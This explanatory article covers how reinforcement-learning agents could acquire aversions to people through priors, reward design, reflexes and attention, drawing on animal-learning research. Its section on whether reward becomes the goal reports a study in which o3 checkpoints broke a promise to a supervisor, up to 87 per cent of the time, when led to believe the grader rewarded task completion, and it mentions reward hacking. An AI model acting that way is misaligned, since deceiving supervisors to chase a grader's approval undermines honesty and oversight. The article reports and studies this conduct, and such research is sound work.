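# Innate priors in reinforcement learning and how agents acquire aversions to people or classes of agents

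## Reward, value and what counts as an aversion

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. The program, which researchers call an agent, takes an action and receives a number that scores the result. It then adjusts itself so that actions that preceded high scores become more common and those that preceded low scores become rarer. Game-playing programs and robots learn this way, as do the language models behind chatbots in the later stages of their training.

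An innate prior is anything in place before the learning under discussion begins that makes some behaviours or beliefs easier to acquire than others. Every agent has some, because somebody has to write the rule that turns outcomes into scores and choose the numbers the agent starts with. The designer may also build in a reflex or start from a network already trained on a large amount of text. Together, these priors and the agent's experience can produce behaviour its designers never planned. A robot that loses points whenever someone blocks its path may come to avoid people in general, and an agent whose worst partners all happened to wear purple may come to avoid anyone wearing that colour.

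Whether either of these is an aversion depends on what produces the behaviour and whether it would stop once people no longer caused a loss of points. Everyday words make both questions hard to state precisely, so this section starts with how the learning works.

### How an agent learns from reward

At each moment the agent is in some state, meaning the situation as its sensors or inputs present it. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and is now usually a neural network.

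Reward is the number an agent receives after an action, and value is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from then on. Yamamori and Robinson (2023) distinguish two kinds of value in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, a review of how reinforcement learning models apply to people. A state value attaches to a situation, such as seeing a cue that has come before electric shocks. A state–action value, written as Q in textbooks, attaches to doing a particular thing in that situation, such as pressing a button when the cue appears. Because values are predictions, an agent can assign a negative value to a person coming round a corner before that person has done anything.

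One standard method, Q-learning, revises the estimate after every action:

Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q′ is the value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between the agent's new estimate and its old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one step.

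For example, a delivery robot meets a person in a corridor. It values driving past the person at 2.0 and taking a longer route at 1.8, so it drives past. The person steps out, the robot brakes hard, and it receives a reward of −5. The best action in the next state has a value of 3.0. With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this experience gives driving past a value of −5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = −2.3. The prediction error is −2.3 − 2.0 = −4.3, so the robot's estimate for driving past changes by 0.1 × −4.3 = −0.43, from 2.0 to 1.57. This small change puts the estimate below 1.8, so a robot that always takes the highest-valued action will take the longer route the next time it meets someone there.

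The same arithmetic, without the term for future states, is also a model of human learning. Yamamori and Robinson write it as Q + α(o − Q), where o is the outcome, such as −1 for a shock. They report that activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracks such prediction errors while people learn to avoid pain.

An agent that always took its highest-valued action would never find out whether its estimates for other actions were wrong, so designers build in exploration. A common method is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one, say, 5 per cent of the time.

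When an agent explores, its next move may be a random mistake, and learning methods differ in whether that mistake counts against the action before it. Q-learning ignores the mistake. Its formula uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so the agent can learn the value of one way of acting from data produced by another. This is called off-policy learning. An on-policy method learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including its random moves. If the robot's next move was a random one worth −1.0, an on-policy update would use that figure in place of 3.0. The new evidence would be −5.9 and the error −7.9, so the estimate for driving past would drop to 1.21 instead of 1.57. The choice of method becomes important when a person changes the agent's next move by reaching for the controls.

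Many modern systems skip the table of values, or use it only as an aid, and adjust the policy directly. In the simplest such method, the change to the network's parameters θ after an episode is

Δθ = α(R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

R is the total reward and b is a baseline, roughly the reward the agent usually gets. The last factor is the direction to nudge the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. If the usual reward is 2 and driving past the person brought −5, the multiplier is −7, and the update weakens whatever in the network led to driving past. Reward is only a multiplier during training. In the plain form of the method, the network never receives it as an input, which matters for the dispute discussed at the end.

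A language model is a neural network that first learns, during pretraining, to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of human writing. Developers then train it further with reward. The conversation so far is the state, the reply is the action, and the reward is a score from either an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a reward model, a network that has learned from human judgements to predict which replies people prefer.

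### What an aversion is

An aversion is a stable disposition to avoid or disfavour something across situations, even when it poses no present danger. A class aversion is triggered by an individual's membership of a group, regardless of what that individual does. The group may be as broad as "humans" or as narrow as "people in yellow jackets". The definition includes "disfavour" because many agents cannot physically move away from people. A program that ranks job applications, for example, can disfavour some applicants by ranking them lower.

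Avoidance is observable behaviour. It can be active, as when a person presses a button to prevent a shock, or passive, as when holding still prevents it. Yamamori and Robinson use the same learning rule for both. Any sensible agent will avoid a falling crate, whether or not it has an aversion to crates, and an agent with a strong aversion to people may never be seen avoiding one if it works in an empty warehouse. Avoidance is therefore fairly weak evidence of an aversion until someone has varied the circumstances.

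A low value estimate comes closer to being an aversion, and in a very simple agent it may be all there is to one. But an estimate like the robot's 1.57 belongs to one action in one state, and it can be perfectly accurate. An agent that adjusts its policy directly may keep no such estimate and still turn away from people every time. An agent can also avoid an action that it estimates to be worth taking. Yamamori and Robinson describe a model of human choice in which the value of the situation biases the choice of action. The overall value of acting is Q + wV, where Q is the estimated value of the action, V is the state value and w is the strength of the bias. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that stepping forward is worth +0.5, but the situation has a value of −2 and w is 0.4. The sum is −0.3, so the agent stays put if staying put is worth 0. People who have to act to prevent a coming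 punishment tend to freeze up in roughly this way, and the review reports that the effect is worse in people with pathological anxiety. Nobody has shown that artificial agents respond this way to people they meet. In the model, though, a bad association with a situation and a bad forecast for an action are separate quantities, and either can cause avoidance.

General risk aversion is a dislike of uncertain outcomes, whatever the cause. Suppose a robot gets a reward of +10 half the time and −8 the other half when it drives past a person, an average of 1, and always gets 0.8 when it takes a detour. A risk-averse robot takes the detour, and would do the same for a wet floor with the same odds. A robot with an aversion to people would avoid the person more readily than the floor.

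An indifferent agent assigns people no positive or negative value. It treats a person as it would any other object of the same size and speed. This can be as bad for the person as aversion, and worse if the person is in the agent's way.

An averse agent has achieved its aim once the person is gone, whereas a hostile agent aims to cause harm and will seek people out to do it. Averse agents can also do harm, by refusing help or leaving someone out of an allocation, but the harm is a by-product of keeping away. The distinction matters because readers may take "the AI has learned to dislike humans" to mean hostility, when the learning mechanisms in question mostly give reason to expect avoidance.

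There is no sharp line for how stable a disposition must be to count as an aversion, and it would be a mistake to draw one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, face the same difficulty with a model's tendency to do what it thinks will score well. They treat this tendency as a property a model has on a specified range of inputs, not as a trait it has or lacks everywhere. That seems right for aversions too. A model might disfavour people in one kind of task and not in another, so a description of the aversion should specify the kind of task in which it appears.

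### Why an agent disfavours someone

Two agents can have the same aversion for different reasons, and the reasons decide what would remove it.

An aversion is instrumental when the agent disfavours people because it predicts that they will interfere with something else, for example by blocking corridors, slowing the work or switching things off. This kind of aversion disappears once the prediction is corrected. A non-instrumental aversion persists after the correction, so the agent avoids people even when it predicts that they won't interfere. As long as people really do interfere, both kinds of aversion produce the same behaviour.

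A reward function can directly give an agent a non-instrumental aversion when its designer takes a common shortcut. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix a person's terminal goals, which are wanted for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which are wanted only as means. For example, a designer who wants no injuries may find injuries too rare to learn from and penalise closeness to people instead. The designer wants distance only as a means to safety, but the agent treats closeness as bad in itself, even when the person is safe behind a glass wall.

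An instrumental aversion might also become a non-instrumental one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives survive training, raises a parallel possibility about goals. If an agent pursues something only as a means to an end, and training never includes cases where the means fails to serve that end, the machinery that tracks the end is not needed and may degrade. Similarly, an agent that avoided humans because they interrupted it could end up avoiding them even when they wouldn't interrupt it. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

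Economists make a related distinction between two reasons employers discriminate. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker can't see the quality that matters, so it judges by a visible trait that has correlated with that quality in the past. In taste-based discrimination, the decision-maker intrinsically prefers one group and favours it even when members of both groups are known to bring equal outcomes. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) applied the first idea to reinforcement learning, and all the agents they trained came to choose partners largely by colour.

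A numerical example shows the difference between statistical and taste-based discrimination. In a game used by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, two partners who both cooperate earn 3 each, while a player who cooperates with a defector earns 0. Suppose 80 per cent of teal partners cooperate but only 50 per cent of purple ones do. A cooperative player can then expect 2.4 from a teal partner and 1.5 from a purple one, so it picks teal. If purple partners improve until 80 per cent of them cooperate too, both colours are worth 2.4, and a statistical discriminator that has learned the new rate has no reason to prefer either. A taste-based discriminator acts as if choosing a purple partner reduced its reward. If that reduction is 0.5, it values a purple partner at 1.9 and still picks teal.

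Information about individuals also helps distinguish statistical discrimination from a taste for one group. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that real employers refine their first impressions through interviews and trial periods. As this evidence accumulates, a statistical discriminator relies less on the visible trait, while a taste for one group does not change.

A reliable purple partner gets passed over whether the discrimination is statistical or taste-based, so the statistical kind is little milder for that partner, even if it seems more rational. The two can also be hard to tell apart. An agent may have learned the purple rate when it was 50 per cent and never checked it again. Its preference for teal now rests on a false belief, and to an observer who knows the true rates it looks like taste. The preference is still statistical, because up-to-date information would remove it,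 but only if the agent takes that information in. Much of the trouble with learned aversions comes from outdated beliefs of this kind.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a delivery robot keeps two metres away from every pedestrian. Its designers penalise collisions, and two metres is a sensible margin at walking speed. The robot is avoiding a present danger, as a careful driver does, and this isn't an aversion. It would be an aversion if the robot also avoided people who posed no risk of collision, for example by routing round pedestrians on the far side of a barrier or serving occupied houses last when nobody is near the path. The most likely cause would be a penalty on closeness of the sort Marklund and colleagues warn about.

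If an assistant ends a conversation after a user has abused it for twenty messages, it is responding to what that individual did, so it is not showing an aversion to a class of people. It may well have an aversion to abusive talk, since a stable disposition to withdraw from abuse, across users and topics, fits the definition. Many developers would want that disposition. It would be worrying, though, if the assistant grew curt with users who merely wrote in the slang or bad spelling that abusive users had tended to use. It would then be judging people by a correlate of abuse, which is statistical discrimination. Saying that an agent "has an aversion" therefore conveys very little without saying what the aversion is to.

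The last agent moves shelves in a warehouse. People walk about in it, but they have never affected the agent's reward, and it ignores them. This is indifference, and one argument holds that any agent without built-in social drives would end up this way. If the reward is the same whether or not a person is in view, the policy update has no consistent tendency to link people with any action, including approach and avoidance. The agent would act the same way if the person were a crate on wheels. It may still hurt someone standing in the aisle. The remedy for indifference is to make the agent assign value to people, whereas an averse agent already assigns them a negative value that should be positive.

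### Does reward become the goal?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent trained with reward doesn't necessarily pursue reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may have nothing to do with reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* borrows his example of a robot that learns to pick up litter. A circuit in the robot's network makes grabbing more likely when litter is near. Grabbing brings reward, so training strengthens the circuit. This explains why the robot becomes disposed to grab litter without assuming that it represents reward.

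The update rule for policies supports him this far, since reward enters it only as a multiplier. So does a well-known experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so running right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

The main objection is that Turner's claim covers too few agents. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports the view of the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The strongest case for this view is an agent that plans. Yamamori and Robinson distinguish model-free learners, which repeat what has worked, from model-based ones, which plan by predicting where each candidate action would lead.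 If a planner predicts the reward of each option and takes the highest, then reward is plainly its goal. Turner's argument was about model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, and it has little force against such a planner.

Language models fall between the two. Training with reward typically adjusts their policy directly, as in the cases Turner's argument covers. But his original argument relied partly on the claim that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A pretrained model has already read a great deal about reward, graders and tests. Turner has since conceded that point, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system whose main aim is the reward signal itself.

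The best evidence so far that training can push a language model in this direction comes from Højmark and colleagues, a team at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They made two versions of each copy they tested and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a different world to each version. In one world, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. They then gave each version a coding task that required it to promise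 a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though it could not complete the task without that tool.

The early model broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the late model, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. A milder experiment on coding style gave similar results. Its documents described the grader as preferring one harmless convention and users or managers as preferring another. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. On two of the four main coding evaluations, though, the growth was small and the evidence was mixed.

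This counts against any strong reading of Turner, on which reward training gives a model habits but no interest in what gets rewarded. It doesn't settle whether reward is the model's ultimate goal. The team says that the measure, by design, can't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The finding also comes from a single family of models before safety training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a narrower effect from a different training set-up, in which a model that learned to exploit flaws in its scoring picked up a wide range of tricks and a slight inclination to use them, but showed little sign of any broader disposition.

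It is hard to tell what motivates an agent by watching it in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that very different motives can earn the same top score. An agent might pursue reward, pursue some distant goal and do what training rewards in the meantime, or follow a collection of local habits that together happen to score well. Training selects on behaviour, so it can't choose among motives that produce the same behaviour. The essay adds that real training stops well short of the optimum, so motives that score below the maximum can persist, and what the agent started with helps determine which ones it keeps. An aversion to people could therefore survive training even if it was never the best policy.

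For aversions, the dispute is about what happens when people no longer reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the company rebuilds its corridors so that nobody can step out in front of the robot. A planner that computes expected reward will stop taking detours as soon as its predictions reflect the change. A model like the late version of o3 might stop on learning that the grader no longer penalizes driving past people, and might start again on reading that it does. But if reward has built a circuit that amounts to "person ahead, turn away", the circuit will keep operating regardless of the current reward until a later update weakens it. For that update to happen, the agent has to try driving past somebody at least occasionally.

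Yamamori and Robinson illustrate learning with a simulation in which pressing a button leads to a shock on 80 per cent of trials in the first half and 20 per cent in the second. The learner's estimate of the button's value falls in the first half and recovers in the second. The estimate recovers because the simulation forces the learner to press on every trial. A learner free to choose might have stopped pressing during the first half and never found out that the button had become mostly safe.

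## What can be built into an agent before it learns

The learner has some estimate of the button's value before ever pressing it. If a designer sets that estimate low enough, a learner free to choose will avoid the button without ever being shocked.

An agent can start with a belief about the chance that meeting a stranger goes well. This belief can be a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about an unknown probability. Its two parameters work like counts of good and bad meetings from before the agent started learning. The agent adds each real meeting to these counts, and its estimate is the share of good meetings in the total.

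Suppose two agents estimate the probability that a meeting with a stranger will go well. The first starts from Beta(1,1), equivalent to having had one good meeting and one bad, so its estimate is 0.5. The second starts from Beta(1,9), which gives 0.1. After five good meetings each, the first agent's estimate rises to (1 + 5)/(2 + 5) = 0.86 and the second's to (1 + 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.40. Both have updated correctly on the same experience, but only the first now expects the next meeting to go well. The second would need 53 good meetings in a row from the start to reach 0.86.

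The size of the starting tally does more harm here than the low starting estimate. An agent with a Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior also begins with an estimate of 0.1, but its tally counts for only one meeting, so five good meetings raise the estimate to 0.85. Making an agent cautious about strangers from the start therefore does little harm, provided a few meetings are enough to change its estimate.

The example also understates the second agent's disadvantage, because it assumes the five meetings take place. Suppose both agents decline any meeting they rate below 0.5. The first agent accepts and learns, while the second declines and its estimate stays at 0.1. Even if somebody forced the second agent through five good meetings, it would go back to declining afterwards, because it would need eight to reach 0.5.

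A designer can build an innate prior into an agent's starting beliefs, its reward function, what it notices, its reflexes, how fast it learns particular associations, or a pretrained network. Some of these priors weaken quickly with experience, while others don't weaken at all.

### Starting values and pretrained networks

In Q-learning, the pessimistic prior is a low starting value. Suppose driving past a person is worth 2.0 to the delivery robot, but the robot's estimate starts at −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot has to drive past people 31 times before its estimate exceeds the 1.8 it assigns to the detour.

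Designers can derive such values from tasks the agent has already learned. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) describes a method meant to stop an agent from bumping into the same walls every time it learns a new task. The agent first learns several tasks in the same surroundings, such as reaching four different goals on one map. For each action in each state, the program calculates how far the action's value falls short of the best action's value, as a fraction of the latter. It averages this shortfall over the tasks and multiplies the average by a measure of how far the tasks agree. If an action falls short by 0.5 in all four tasks, it scores 0.5, above the cut-off of 0.35 used on that map. If it falls short in only one, it scores about 0.12, which is below the cut-off.

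The program then infers the reward for the condemned actions and uses it to train a separate set of values, which serves as the prior. When the agent explores during a new task and proposes an action that the prior rates below average, the program replaces it with a better-rated one 95 per cent of the time.

On a grid of 21 by 24 cells, the agent hit fewer obstacles and did better from the start than the same learner without the prior. It also had fewer accidents on an island surrounded by water and in a simulated space with 12 hazards, although the last result comes from only three runs.

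The method does not distinguish people from walls. If people got in the way during all the earlier tasks, it would score moving towards people as consistently bad, and the agent would start its next task rarely trying that action. Karimpanal and colleagues say that wrongly marking a safe action as bad merely slows learning. That is a fair description for walls, but the agent could take a long time to discover that the people in a new workplace are helpful. Suppose it has four possible actions and explores on 10 per cent of its steps. Without the prior, it would try any given action at random about once in 40 steps. With the prior against moving towards people, it would try that action at random about once in 800.

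The prior can also stop helping when the environment changes. The team altered the map in four ways and used the old prior as a starting point for learning a new one. This gave the agent a head start in three cases. In the fourth, where they shifted most obstacles two cells up and to the right, the old prior was slightly worse than starting from scratch.

A pretrained network is a much larger starting point of the same kind, since its weights already encode what earlier training rewarded. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to giving a robot a policy trained elsewhere. A fixed policy protects the robot only in situations like those it was trained on, and it's hard to tell exactly what the policy has learned to avoid. The second objection matters more for aversions, because a tendency to steer away from people may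 be spread over millions of weights, whereas a designer can read a starting value of −3 off a table. A language model's earlier training includes a great deal of human writing about people and machines, which also gives the model dispositions.

### Built-in rewards

Designers think about the reward function more than any other prior, and the plainest way to write an aversion into it is to penalise closeness to people. Less obviously, an automatic search can arrive at the same penalty without anyone deciding to include it.

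In 2010 the computer scientists Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg took an evolutionary view of where rewards come from. Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, but an animal doesn't receive a reward for each descendant. It finds sugar pleasant and injury painful, and those built-in rewards tend to lead to descendants. The same separation applies to machines. Let F be the outer goal, a score for the agent's whole life, and let R be the reward the agent learns from. The best built-in reward is

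R* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over all candidate rewards R

where h is the history that results when an agent learns from R in one of the environments it might face. Nothing requires R* to equal F. An agent with a short life or limited powers of planning may score higher on F by learning from some other reward.

Suppose the outer goal is the number of parcels a robot delivers. One candidate reward gives a point per delivery and nothing else. A robot with this reward runs into crowds at first and succeeds on half of its first 500 runs, then on 90 per cent of later runs. A second candidate adds a penalty for being near people. A robot with this reward avoids crowds from the first day and succeeds on 80 per cent of its runs, but it never learns the short cuts through busy places. Over 1,000 runs, the first robot makes 700 deliveries and the second makes 800, so the search selects the reward with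 the penalty. Over 10,000 runs, the totals are 8,800 and 8,000, so the search selects the reward without it.

Although the outer goal in this example includes nothing about people, the search still produces a robot with a non-instrumental aversion to them. A designer who did everything else correctly could get this result by making the simulated life too short.

Sanchez and colleagues studied a case in which the outer goal gives the agent no useful signal. In their simulated world, Sidewalk, an agent has to reach an object without stepping into the street. Stepping into the street ends the episode but brings no penalty, so an ordinary learner gets little information from it. The team therefore designed by hand a penalty that acts as fear.

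The researchers made 38 sequences of danger, each recording what the agent sees over three actions that take it towards the street, and 38 sequences of moves in other directions. They trained a neural network with a memory store to tell the two sets apart. While the agent explores, the network compares the agent's last three views with the stored sequences and outputs a probability that the agent is repeating a dangerous one. When the probability passes a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward. The researchers compare this to a parent's warning about a hot stove, because the agent can learn about the danger from someone else's examples without dying first.

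Episodes could last up to 150 steps. Averaged over five runs, the ordinary learner survived for 115 steps. The agent with fear survived for 129 steps when its fear threshold was 0.25, low enough for a faint resemblance to danger to trigger fear. It survived for 135 steps at 0.60 but only 108 at 0.95, fewer than the ordinary learner. Its average reward for the task itself was 0.001 or less at every threshold, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that starts from a known optimal policy. Sanchez and colleagues liken the 0.25 threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people fear things that merely resemble a threat.

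An older version of the fear signal did worse. It estimated danger from a single view instead of a sequence, and its penalty was almost always on. An agent under a constant penalty does best by ending the episode quickly, and this one lasted only 61 steps. A robot that loses points whenever a person is in sight would have a similar incentive to end its shift early.

Sanchez and colleagues warn that the method doesn't specify which features of the examples the agent comes to fear. If the examples are unbalanced, or carry an unnoticed bias against some group of people, the agent's behaviour may entrench that bias. They didn't test this, but it could happen with 38 examples. If a person in a yellow jacket stood near the kerb in most of the dangerous sequences and few of the safe ones, the network could tell the two sets apart by the jacket.

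### Reflexes

A reflex is a built-in tendency to act in a certain way, whatever the agent has learned about the results. A simple artificial example is a robot that backs away whenever something warm comes within a metre. It backs away from both people and radiators, and because it never stays near them, it gets no experience of what would happen if it stayed.

A reflex can also act on learned predictions. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that search for a hidden target in unknown surroundings, guided partly by radio signals. One module learns which signals tend to precede good or bad outcomes. A function that the designers supply then turns each prediction into a push towards or away from particular actions. This is close to the Q + wV rule from the model of human choice, where a bad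 association with a situation can hold the agent back from an action it rates highly. The agents learned faster than standard ones and spent less time in regions of high uncertainty.

The agent learns what a signal predicts, but it is built to retreat when a signal predicts something bad. If the radio signals came from phones, and phones had tended to appear before delays, the same design would make the agent avoid anyone carrying one.

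### What the agent notices and what it learns quickly

Suppose a robot slips on a wet floor while a person stands nearby, and receives a reward of −5. It has to work out which of the two to associate with the slip. In a simple model of this kind of learning, each cue's value changes by

s × α × error

where s is how strongly the agent's perception registers the cue. Designers have good reasons to make a robot notice people, so let s be 0.9 for the person and 0.3 for the puddle. With both values at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the person's value falls to −0.45 and the puddle's to −0.15, although the puddle caused the slip.

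With this kind of attention, the person's value also rises faster than the puddle's when something good happens while the person is around. An agent that notices people more than anything else may become strongly averse or strongly drawn to them, depending on its experience.

A learning rate that depends on the pairing can create a bias that more experience doesn't remove. Suppose a robot learns at a rate of 0.3 when a person precedes a bad outcome and 0.1 when a person precedes a good one. If half its meetings bring +1 and half bring −1, the true average is 0, but the robot's estimate settles around −0.5, where the upward and downward corrections balance. With the Beta prior, by contrast, enough meetings eventually outweigh any starting tally.

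Preparedness is a built-in readiness to learn some associations faster than others. The term comes from Martin Seligman. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* recounts his argument that people and animals learn prepared associations faster, lose them more slowly and keep them despite contrary information. To demonstrate preparedness, an experimenter has to show that the speed of learning depends on the pairing of cue and outcome, not just on how noticeable the cue is or how bad the outcome is.

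### Taste, shock and snakes

In the classic demonstration, *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966), Garcia and Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off lights and sound at each lick, so every rat experienced the taste and the audiovisual signal together. Some rats then received electric shocks, while others became ill from a toxin or X-rays. When the experimenters later tested the taste and the signal separately, the shocked rats avoided the lights and sound but not the taste, and the ill rats did the reverse.

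This crossover rules out two simple explanations. If the taste had just been easier to notice, both groups should have avoided it. If illness had just been worse than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did.

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the study had no control groups and that critics had a reasonable alternative explanation. Illness might temporarily make rats wary of any new taste, and shock might make them wary of any new light or noise, even if the rats had learned no association. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but fade quickly. Rats avoided a new taste 35 minutes after an injection that made them ill, but not six hours after one.

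Miller and Domjan then ran a version whose results these effects couldn't explain. In a single trial, six groups of rats licked a spout that produced either a light or a sweet taste, then received a shock, an illness-inducing injection or a harmless injection. The next day, the shocked rats were made ill and the ill rats were shocked, so that all of them had experienced both. On the sixth day, the rats that had experienced light before shock, or taste before illness, almost entirely refused the spout that produced their cue. The rats with the opposite pairings showed no sign of learning.

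Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, looked for the same selectivity in monkeys that learn fear by watching others. They used 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake. They filmed two other monkeys reacting with terror to snakes, then edited the film so that the same terror appeared to be a reaction to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Each observer watched one version over 12 sessions. Before and after these sessions, the experimenters put food behind the actual toy snake or artificial flowers and timed how long the observer took to reach over for it, up to 60 seconds. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

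Before watching the films, the monkeys reached readily over both snakes and flowers. Afterwards, those that had watched the snake film hesitated much longer and showed more distress, while those that had watched the flower film behaved as before. A second experiment with 20 monkeys gave the same result for a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Every monkey saw both toys on film, but the crocodile appeared to cause the terror for one group and the rabbit for the other. The first group came to fear the crocodile, but the second feared neither toy.

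Tests of an artificial agent can miss a prior on learning speed if they are run before the agent's first bad experience. The monkeys, for example, showed no fear of snakes before training, so a test at that point would have found no difference between their responses to snakes and to flowers.

### A fear module, or just attention?

Researchers disagree about what evolution built into these animals. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose a fear module, a dedicated brain system centred on the amygdala. They argue that it responds more readily to threats from the evolutionary past than to other things, works automatically, and is under little conscious control. *The Malicious Serpent*, a review of research on snake fear, cites experiments in which people learned to fear snakes from pictures they weren't aware of seeing.

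The opposing view is that primates evolved a tendency to look at snakes but acquire the fear through ordinary learning. *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (Sotala, 2020) presents the case for this view that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes, Nick Chater and Dominic Dwyer made that year. Experiments have rarely found that people learn to fear pictures of snakes and spiders faster than neutral pictures, and telling people that no more shocks are coming does reduce the fear. The early finding that such fears fade more slowly came mostly from one laboratory, and a large majority of all the studies found no difference. The heart rates of babies aged six to nine months drop more when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, and a falling heart rate is a sign of attention rather than fear.

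Evolution readily reshapes jaws and teeth to suit the local food, but it largely leaves blood circulation alone because so much else depends on it. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer suspect that evolution likewise changes what minds attend to more readily than how they learn, because such changes are safer.

The human evidence favours attention as the explanation, but the monkey evidence is harder to reconcile with it. Cook and Mineka couldn't see how closely their monkeys watched because the screen blocked the view, so the snake group may have paid more attention. In an earlier experiment of theirs, however, monkeys learned about equally fast whether filmed snakes or filmed flowers signalled a reward. If snakes only attracted more attention, the monkeys should have learned faster from them there too. This suggests something specific to the pairing of snakes with fear, though one experiment with a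 complicated task is weak evidence.

*A new account of the conditioning bias to out-groups* (Dang, Xiao and Mao, 2015) discusses experiments that extended the idea of preparedness from fear of snakes to fear of people from other social groups. One alternative explanation is latent inhibition, the tendency to learn more slowly about things one has often met without consequence. Someone who has had thousands of uneventful meetings with their own group and few with another would learn to fear the second group faster, even with no built-in bias against anyone. An artificial agent whose training data contained one group far more often than another could likewise learn an aversion to the less familiar group faster.

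Cook and Mineka's monkeys had never encountered a snake, so something about the toy snake's appearance must have set it apart for them. They may have had a complete inborn image of a snake, or they may have responded to a few telltale features. People tend to fear animals that they rate as slimy or sudden in their movements, but the toys were neither, and Cook and Mineka concluded that their results didn't clearly support either explanation. A prior about people would similarly need a pattern in the sensor data that picks out a person before the agent has learned what a person is.

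## Whether a built-in drive can be about people

A built-in fear of snakes might need only a detector for something long and coiled. A built-in dislike of people would have to cover a stranger in the corridor, a voice on the phone and somebody the agent infers is behind a door. These have no appearance in common and are linked only by the concept of a person, which an agent doesn't have before it has learned anything.

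In 2022 Alex Turner argued that this rules out any direct built-in attitude to such things in brains, and probably in machines. If he is right, nobody can build "avoid humans" into an untrained agent, by accident or on purpose, and an aversion to people has to start from something cruder.

### Turner's argument

Turner starts with an engineering problem. Suppose somebody wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn something like the human concept of a tree, so the designer might hope to write a reward function that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are. Before training, though, the concept doesn't exist, and nobody can say which parts of the network will come to encode it. The designer can't write the look-up. Turner thinks that genes are in the same position with respect to a growing brain. His main example is the fear of death, but the argument works the same way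 for people:

1. An agent learns the concept "human" from experience.
2. The concept forms at no place in the network that anyone could predict.
3. A circuit that exists before learning can respond only to signals that arrive at predictable places.
4. So no such circuit can respond to the concept "human", and none can directly attach liking or fear to it.

Turner accepts that genes influence the whole adult brain, and that a fixed circuit can respond to raw sensory input because nerve fibres from the eye arrive in a predictable place. Genes could therefore wire a detector for cute faces to reward. But he thinks they probably couldn't build a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, someone is thinking about their family or judging that another person has higher status. He put the chance that genes do have access to several concepts of this kind at about 4 per cent, raised it to 8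 after a conversation with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3.

### Do the premises hold?

One argument that concepts are learned compares the information in the genome with the brain's storage capacity. The human genome holds on the order of 10⁹ bits, only a fraction of which affect how the brain is wired, while the connections in an adult's cortex and cerebellum could store around 10¹⁵ bits. The genome is too small to specify each connection, so experience must supply most of the detail. This doesn't show that any particular concept is learned, since a short program can generate a large structure, and "human" might be among the few concepts worth specifying in the genome.

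Studies of perception provide more direct evidence that the concept of a person is learned. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. When researchers in the 1960s tested people from 16 societies, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. If upbringing affects how long a line looks, it's hard to believe that the concept of a person is innate. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to learn the concept, although a pretrained network already has it when later training begins.

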